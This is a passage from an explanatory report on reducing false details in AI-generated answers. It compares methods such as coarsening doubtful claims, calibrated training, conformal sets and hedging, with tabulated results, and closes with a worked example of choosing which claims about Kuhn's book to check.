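Inattention could also be temporary. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which two witnesses each made one right statement and one wrong one. One witness was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Afterward, adults who could concentrate believed the witness who was confident only when right, while adults doing another mental task believed the one who was always confident. The carry-over experiment could give some readers a second task, such as remembering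 a number, to see how far the results depend on careful reading.

Real readers will probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the experiment has to be large enough to detect differences of a few points. If readers' average beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251 readers per group

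The three main versions would then need about 750 readers in total, or about 1,000 with a fourth group who saw only the year. Detecting an excess of 2 or 3 points would take several times as many.

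## Choosing how much detail to state and what to verify

Nobody has yet measured how far readers' trust in an answer's general claims carries over to its details, but designers can already reduce the number of false details that readers see. When a model's confidence in a detail is low, a system can delete the detail, make it less specific, mark it as doubtful or look it up. These options differ in the resources they require and in how much useful information they preserve. Readers also have to choose which details to check, since they usually have time for only a few.

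### One claim through Selective Abstraction

Selective Abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues propose, coarsens the doubtful claims in a finished answer and leaves the rest alone. Here is how it would treat the wrong date for the second edition of Kuhn's book, with invented confidence scores:

1. The model writes its answer and splits it into atomic claims, one of which is "The second edition appeared in 1972".
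2. The model reads the whole list of claims and gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 100, with a short reason. This claim gets 60.
3. Because 60 is below the chosen threshold of 85, the model writes a specificity ladder for the claim: 1972, the 1970s, the twentieth century and, finally, nothing at all.
4. The model scores each rung, taking the first score as its starting point. The 1970s gets 88 and the twentieth century 99.
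5. A program picks the most specific version that scores above 85, which is "the 1970s".
6. The model combines the chosen versions of all the claims into a new answer.

With a threshold of 50, the false year would have stayed, and with 95, the reader would have learned only that the second edition came out in the twentieth century.

A higher threshold therefore lowers the risk (the share of claims without support) but also the coverage (the share of the original information that remains). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote an answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, and the answer's risk was 25.9%. A threshold of 90 reduced the risk to 13.7% and kept 83% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 5.6% and kept 47%.

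The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes this trade-off in one number:

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

where φ is the coverage and R(φ) is the risk at that coverage. A lower AURC is better. Joining the three Marburg points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.07 between 47% and 100% coverage. If the method had removed true and false information equally, the risk would have stayed at 25.9% and the area would have been about 0.14.

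Goren and colleagues tested five models on the 183 biographies from FActScore and 76 questions from LongFact. They compared Selective Abstraction with a simpler method that deletes every claim below the threshold. The table shows AURC multiplied by 100, over the range of coverage that both methods reached.

| Model | Biographies: deleting | Biographies: coarsening | Reduction | LongFact: deleting | LongFact: coarsening | Reduction |
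|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 9.93% |

Coarsening was better than deleting in all ten comparisons. The largest gain, for GPT-5.2, was a 35.61% relative reduction in the area, not a drop of 36 percentage points in its error rate. In absolute terms, the area fell much more for gpt-oss-120b, which had many more errors to remove.

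The ladder seems to matter less than rewriting the claims at all. On average, Selective Abstraction's AURC was only 7% lower on biographies and 8% lower on LongFact than when the model rewrote each doubtful claim in one step, without a ladder. Simply telling the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked less well, with risk about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact at the same coverage.

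A designer can use a sample of checked claims to choose a threshold that gives a target risk of error. For each claim, the designer finds the lowest threshold at which the chosen version is true, which is 0 if the original was already true. For a target risk of 10%, the designer sets the threshold just high enough to make about 90% of the claims true. In repeated tests, the actual risk was close to the target on average. Thresholds chosen on LongFact worked less well on biographies, so a new subject needs a new sample.

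Selective Abstraction is slow because a biography contained about 50 claims on average, and each claim had four or five less specific versions. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds for an ordinary answer and 281 seconds with Selective Abstraction, even though the program handled the claims in parallel. The smaller gpt-oss-20b went from 8.5 seconds to 80. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer took 231 seconds and reduced its risk only from 80.9% to 79.3%, while Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80 reduced it to 64.2% and kept 76% of the information.

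Whether people would prefer the coarsened answer depends on which model wrote it. Goren and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge which of two answers would be more useful to the person asking. It chose the coarsened answer in 58 of 100 pairs and the ordinary one in 21, with 21 ties. For answers by GPT-5.2, however, it chose the ordinary version 12 times and the coarsened one 3 times. Often both versions were about equally correct and the ordinary one told the reader more. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model on 25, so the result rests mostly on a model's ratings of usefulness.

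### About 260 coarser claims

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* describes a related method, compositional selective specificity (CSS), which keeps each claim, makes it less specific or omits it. Where Selective Abstraction relies on the model's confidence in its own claims, CSS uses a separate scorer to compare each version of a claim with the evidence available for the question. The scorer combines a language model's judgment with simpler checks on words and names.

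The scorer needs one threshold for original claims and another for coarser ones. The researchers set both using checked claims held back from the test. They considered only pairs of thresholds for which they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the remaining claims lacked support. Among these, they chose the pair with the highest utility, where a supported original claim earns 1 point, a supported coarser one 0.6, an omission 0 and an unsupported claim of either kind −1.

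GPT-5.4 wrote answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, and these contained 11,705 claims.

| Method | Claims left | Supported | Specificity kept | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.30% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withholding whole answers | 7,365 | 98.25% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.77% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| CSS with thresholds fixed in advance | 10,948 | 99.34% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
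| CSS with chosen thresholds | 11,085 | 98.65% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

CSS cut the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to 150, while deletion cut it to about 133. The advantage of CSS is that it keeps more information, but the table shows that the gain is small. A coarser claim counts as 0.6 of an original one, so keeping 93.8% of the specificity with 11,085 claims means that about 10,824 were original and 261 were coarser. Deletion kept 10,823 original claims, so CSS added only about 261 coarser claims, of which about 247 were supported.

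Whether those claims are worth having depends on how much harm an error does. CSS gains 247 × 0.6 = 148 points from them but leaves about 17 more unsupported claims than deletion does. Deletion would be better if an unsupported claim did more than about nine times as much harm as a supported original claim does good. That could be true of a drug dose, but probably not of a film's release date.

The support rates also depend on yes-or-no labels for whether the "prompt evidence" supported each version of a claim. These labels are hard to assess because the paper doesn't specify who or what assigned them. The researchers did not use SAFE, the usual checker for LongFact, so their 92.3% isn't comparable with other scores on the same questions.

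### Training a model to choose the level

Both methods edit an answer after the model has written it. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to give a suitably coarse answer on the first attempt. They rewrote each model's sampled answers to stop at the level of detail on which at least 16 of 20 agreed. If no level had that much agreement, the model learned to reply "I don't know". The training also used other facts for which the model could pick the right answer from a list of alternatives. The trained model needs to generate only one answer per question.

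The table shows average scores on the test questions about famous people. Scores range from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a correct answer at the finest level of detail, and "I don't know" scores 0. The prompt asked for the most specific reliable answer. DRAG combined 20 sampled answers, and the fixed cut shortened every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year.

| | Untrained | Prompt | DRAG | Best fixed cut | Trained |
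|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral, dates | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, dates | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma, dates | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| LFM, places | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral, places | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, places | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
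| Gemma, places | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Training improved the score in seven of the eight cases, but it was clearly the best remedy in only two: Ministral on dates and LFM on places. It barely beat the fixed cut for LFM on dates, and barely beat DRAG for Qwen on dates. The fixed cut had an advantage because Ellinger and Groh chose its level from the test results. Training did worst with Gemma, the largest model. On dates, it did worse than both DRAG and the fixed cut. On places, it slightly lowered Gemma's score, while the prompt, which takes almost no effort, raised the score from 0.19 to 0.33.

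A model can also score higher while declining to answer many questions. Training raised Ministral's average score on places to 0.05, although its accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. Its correct answers earned at most 0.32 points per question on average, so to score 0.05 it can have got at most 27% of the questions wrong. It therefore left at least 41% unanswered.

Gemma had the opposite problem on new kinds of questions, such as ones about authors. Training raised its accuracy from 25% to 36% but also replaced many "I don't know" replies with wrong answers. This happened in 916 of the 1,103 cases where the untrained model's answer was better. Ellinger and Groh suspect that their 16-out-of-20 rule taught Gemma to answer even when its samples disagreed.

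A prompt can also fail completely. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, told Mistral-7B, a small open model, to include only information it was 80%, 90% or 100% confident about. They counted how many of its biographies reached that level of accuracy. They also trained the model on biographies with the lowest-confidence facts removed.

| | At least 80% accurate | At least 90% accurate | 100% accurate |
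|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Stating an accuracy target in the prompt, without training, slightly lowered the success rate. Training helped, but most biographies still missed their target. The trained model met the 100% target more often than any lower one. Because any biography that is 100% accurate is also at least 90% accurate, a user who wanted 90% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%. An accuracy target in a prompt isn't a reliable control until someone has tested its effect.

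### Answer sets and confidence scores

Sampling can also produce a coarser claim with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a vague claim as a set of possible answers. The method samples many answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common group and adds the nearest ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

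Their example is the question of when Brexit happened. Suppose, with invented counts, that 11 of 20 sampled answers are 2020, 6 are 2016 and 3 are 2019. If the set of years has to cover half the answers, the claim is "2020". At 70%, the method adds 2019, because it is closer to 2020 than 2016 is, and the claim becomes "2019 or 2020". At 90%, the claim becomes "between 2016 and 2020".

Questions with checked answers show how much the sets must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The guarantee applies to the average error rate on similar questions, not to any single claim. Jiang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard test of short questions. Their marking did not penalize vague answers, so the result doesn't mean the smaller model knew more.

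Every method that relies on confidence works better if the scores are good. In Selective Abstraction, gpt-oss-120b gave a random true claim a higher score than a random false one 74% of the time. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, describe CURE, which trains a model to attach a confidence score to each claim. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to write separate, checkable claims with scores.
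2. It learns to prefer a version of its answer with corrected scores over the same answer with the original ones.
3. It earns rewards for correct claims, while the scores themselves don't affect the training.

The second and third stages need to be separate. When Liu and Wang rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence scores together, the model learned to give almost every claim a high score, with about 95% of scores above 0.9.

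With all three stages, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. The scores for its claims improved less. The chance that a true claim scored higher than a false one rose from 54% to 67% on a third test, FactBench, but fell from 69% to 68% on biographies. CURE deletes claims with low scores and shows the scores of the rest. A designer could use the same scores to decide which claims to make less specific.

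The costs of these remedies fall at different times.

| Remedy | Work before release | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A test on the chosen model | Almost none |
| Fixed cut | Choosing a level for each kind of fact | Finding and shortening dates or places |
| DRAG | None | 20 sampled answers in Ellinger and Groh's test, and a step to combine them |
| Selective Abstraction | Checked claims to set the threshold | Scores for all claims and ladders for doubtful ones |
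| CSS | Checked claims to fit the scorer and thresholds | Finding evidence and scoring two versions of each claim |
| Conformal linguistic calibration | Checked questions to set the coverage | Sampling, grouping and rewriting |
| Ellinger and Groh's training | 20 samples per question about dates or places, and a training run | None |
| CURE | Checked claims and three stages of training | Writing out claims and scores before the answer |

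The prompt is worth trying first because it takes almost no extra effort and worked best for Gemma on places. Training makes more sense for a system that answers many questions of the same kind. CSS suits systems that already retrieve documents. The extra time for Selective Abstraction is easier to justify for a long report than for a quick chat.

### When a vaguer answer isn't better

Vagueness can make a weak system look reliable. At a threshold of 98, Selective Abstraction turned gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor into a paragraph that included "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult". The risk fell from 70% to 17%, but only 18% of the information remained. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* warns of this and recommends reporting the share of supported claims together with how much specificity was kept. Ellinger and Groh compared their models' answers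 with generic ones such as "an author", under a rule that prefers any correct answer to a wrong one. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. A preference test like this rewards saying almost nothing, so it needs a generic answer as a baseline.

A system can also be consistently confident in a wrong detail. The first version of the Cukor biography gave his birth as 4 August 1899 and his death as 11 August 1993. At a threshold of 75, the birth date became "the 1890s", which is true, but the full date of death stayed, even though Cukor died in January 1983. Readers who see a vague date beside an exact one will probably assume that the system had good grounds for the exact one, so making some details vaguer may increase trust in the false ones that remain. Sampling has the same weakness, as the 20 identical wrong years for Urey's birth showed. Only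 outside evidence can catch such errors, which is a reason to prefer CSS or a database lookup for details that matter.

Some users need an exact figure, such as a page number for a footnote. The point values used for CSS show how the right threshold depends on the use. Suppose a decade is 95% likely to be right. Stating it scores 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.52 points on average. Stating the exact year with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), so the year is better only if p is above 76%. In a footnote, a vague reference such as "somewhere in the second half of the book" is worth nothing, so an exact page is worth giving if p is above 50%. But if a wrong page loses 9 points instead of 1, p has to be above 90%. A system can't set these values without information about what the answer is for, and a single threshold for every user and every kind of detail will often be wrong. When an exact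 figure matters and confidence is low, the system should look it up or tell the user that it hasn't confirmed it.

### Stating doubt and marking doubtful passages

A system can also keep the detail and add a warning. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such warnings with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the web.

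| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges reduced agreement and increased accuracy by statistically significant amounts. The effects of general hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were also less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid such wording.

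The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because half of the answers were wrong, which made any extra caution worthwhile. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges could lead people to reject good answers. Each hedge also applied to the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to doubt about a single detail, such as a date.

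In the experiment described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed confidence. When an answer expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look it up. A reader will therefore probably take an unhedged page number as certain. Hedging a detail can still leave it ambiguous. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year, whereas "in 1879" makes it clear that the answer covers only the year.

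Highlighting can show which words or phrases are uncertain. Kim and colleagues conclude that marking uncertain passages is promising, especially when the marks are accurate, citing studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues on computer code and by Spatharioti and colleagues on search. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a program for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text.

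Readers can reasonably trust the unmarked details somewhat more than the answer as a whole. Suppose 10 of 40 details are wrong, and the program marks 10 details, 6 of them wrong. The other 30 include 4 errors, so they are 87% accurate, compared with 75% for all 40. But a reader who treats those 30 as verified will still accept four false details. A label such as "not checked" on the unmarked text might help, though it would need testing with readers.

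### Three checks on the Kuhn answer

A reader with time for only three checks should choose the claims with the highest expected cost:

priority = chance of error × cost of an error

The table applies this to the eight claims about Kuhn's book for two readers. One wants to quote the book in an essay with a footnote, and the other is revising for an exam on its argument. The chances of error are rough guesses made before any checking. The page number has the highest chance, in line with the earlier results for references. The harm from each error is scored from 0 to 10.

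| Claim | Chance of error | Essay: cost | Essay: priority | Exam: cost | Exam: priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theme | 5% | 8 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2. The 1960s | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 3. 1962 | 3% | 3 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 4. Publisher | 5% | 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Postscript | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 6. Second edition in 1972 | 20% | 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 7. Wording of the quotation | 25% | 10 | 2.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
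| 8. Page 150 | 60% | 6 | 3.60 | 0 | 0 |

The essay writer should check the page number, the wording and the date of the second edition, because those three claims account for 7.10 of the total expected loss of 7.81, or 91%. The first three claims are the easiest to judge but account for only 7%. The exam student should check the theme first and can ignore the page number, although it is the claim most likely to be wrong.

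The exact guesses don't matter much. If the essay writer halved the estimated chance that the page is wrong, the same three claims would still come first. The time each check takes can matter more, so when some checks are much slower than others, it is better to divide each claim's priority by the minutes needed to check it and start with the claim that has the highest result.

One source can often settle several claims. With a searchable copy of the second edition, the essay writer could confirm the wording and find that it is on page 111, not 150. The copyright page of the same copy would correct 1972 to 1970 and confirm 1962 and the publisher. Reading the full sentence would also show how Kuhn hedges the quoted words, which none of the eight claims covers.

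After finding two errors in three checks, the writer should trust the answer's remaining details less and check any that the essay uses. If the writer can't get a copy of the book, the safest course is to leave out the quotation and describe Kuhn's argument in general terms.
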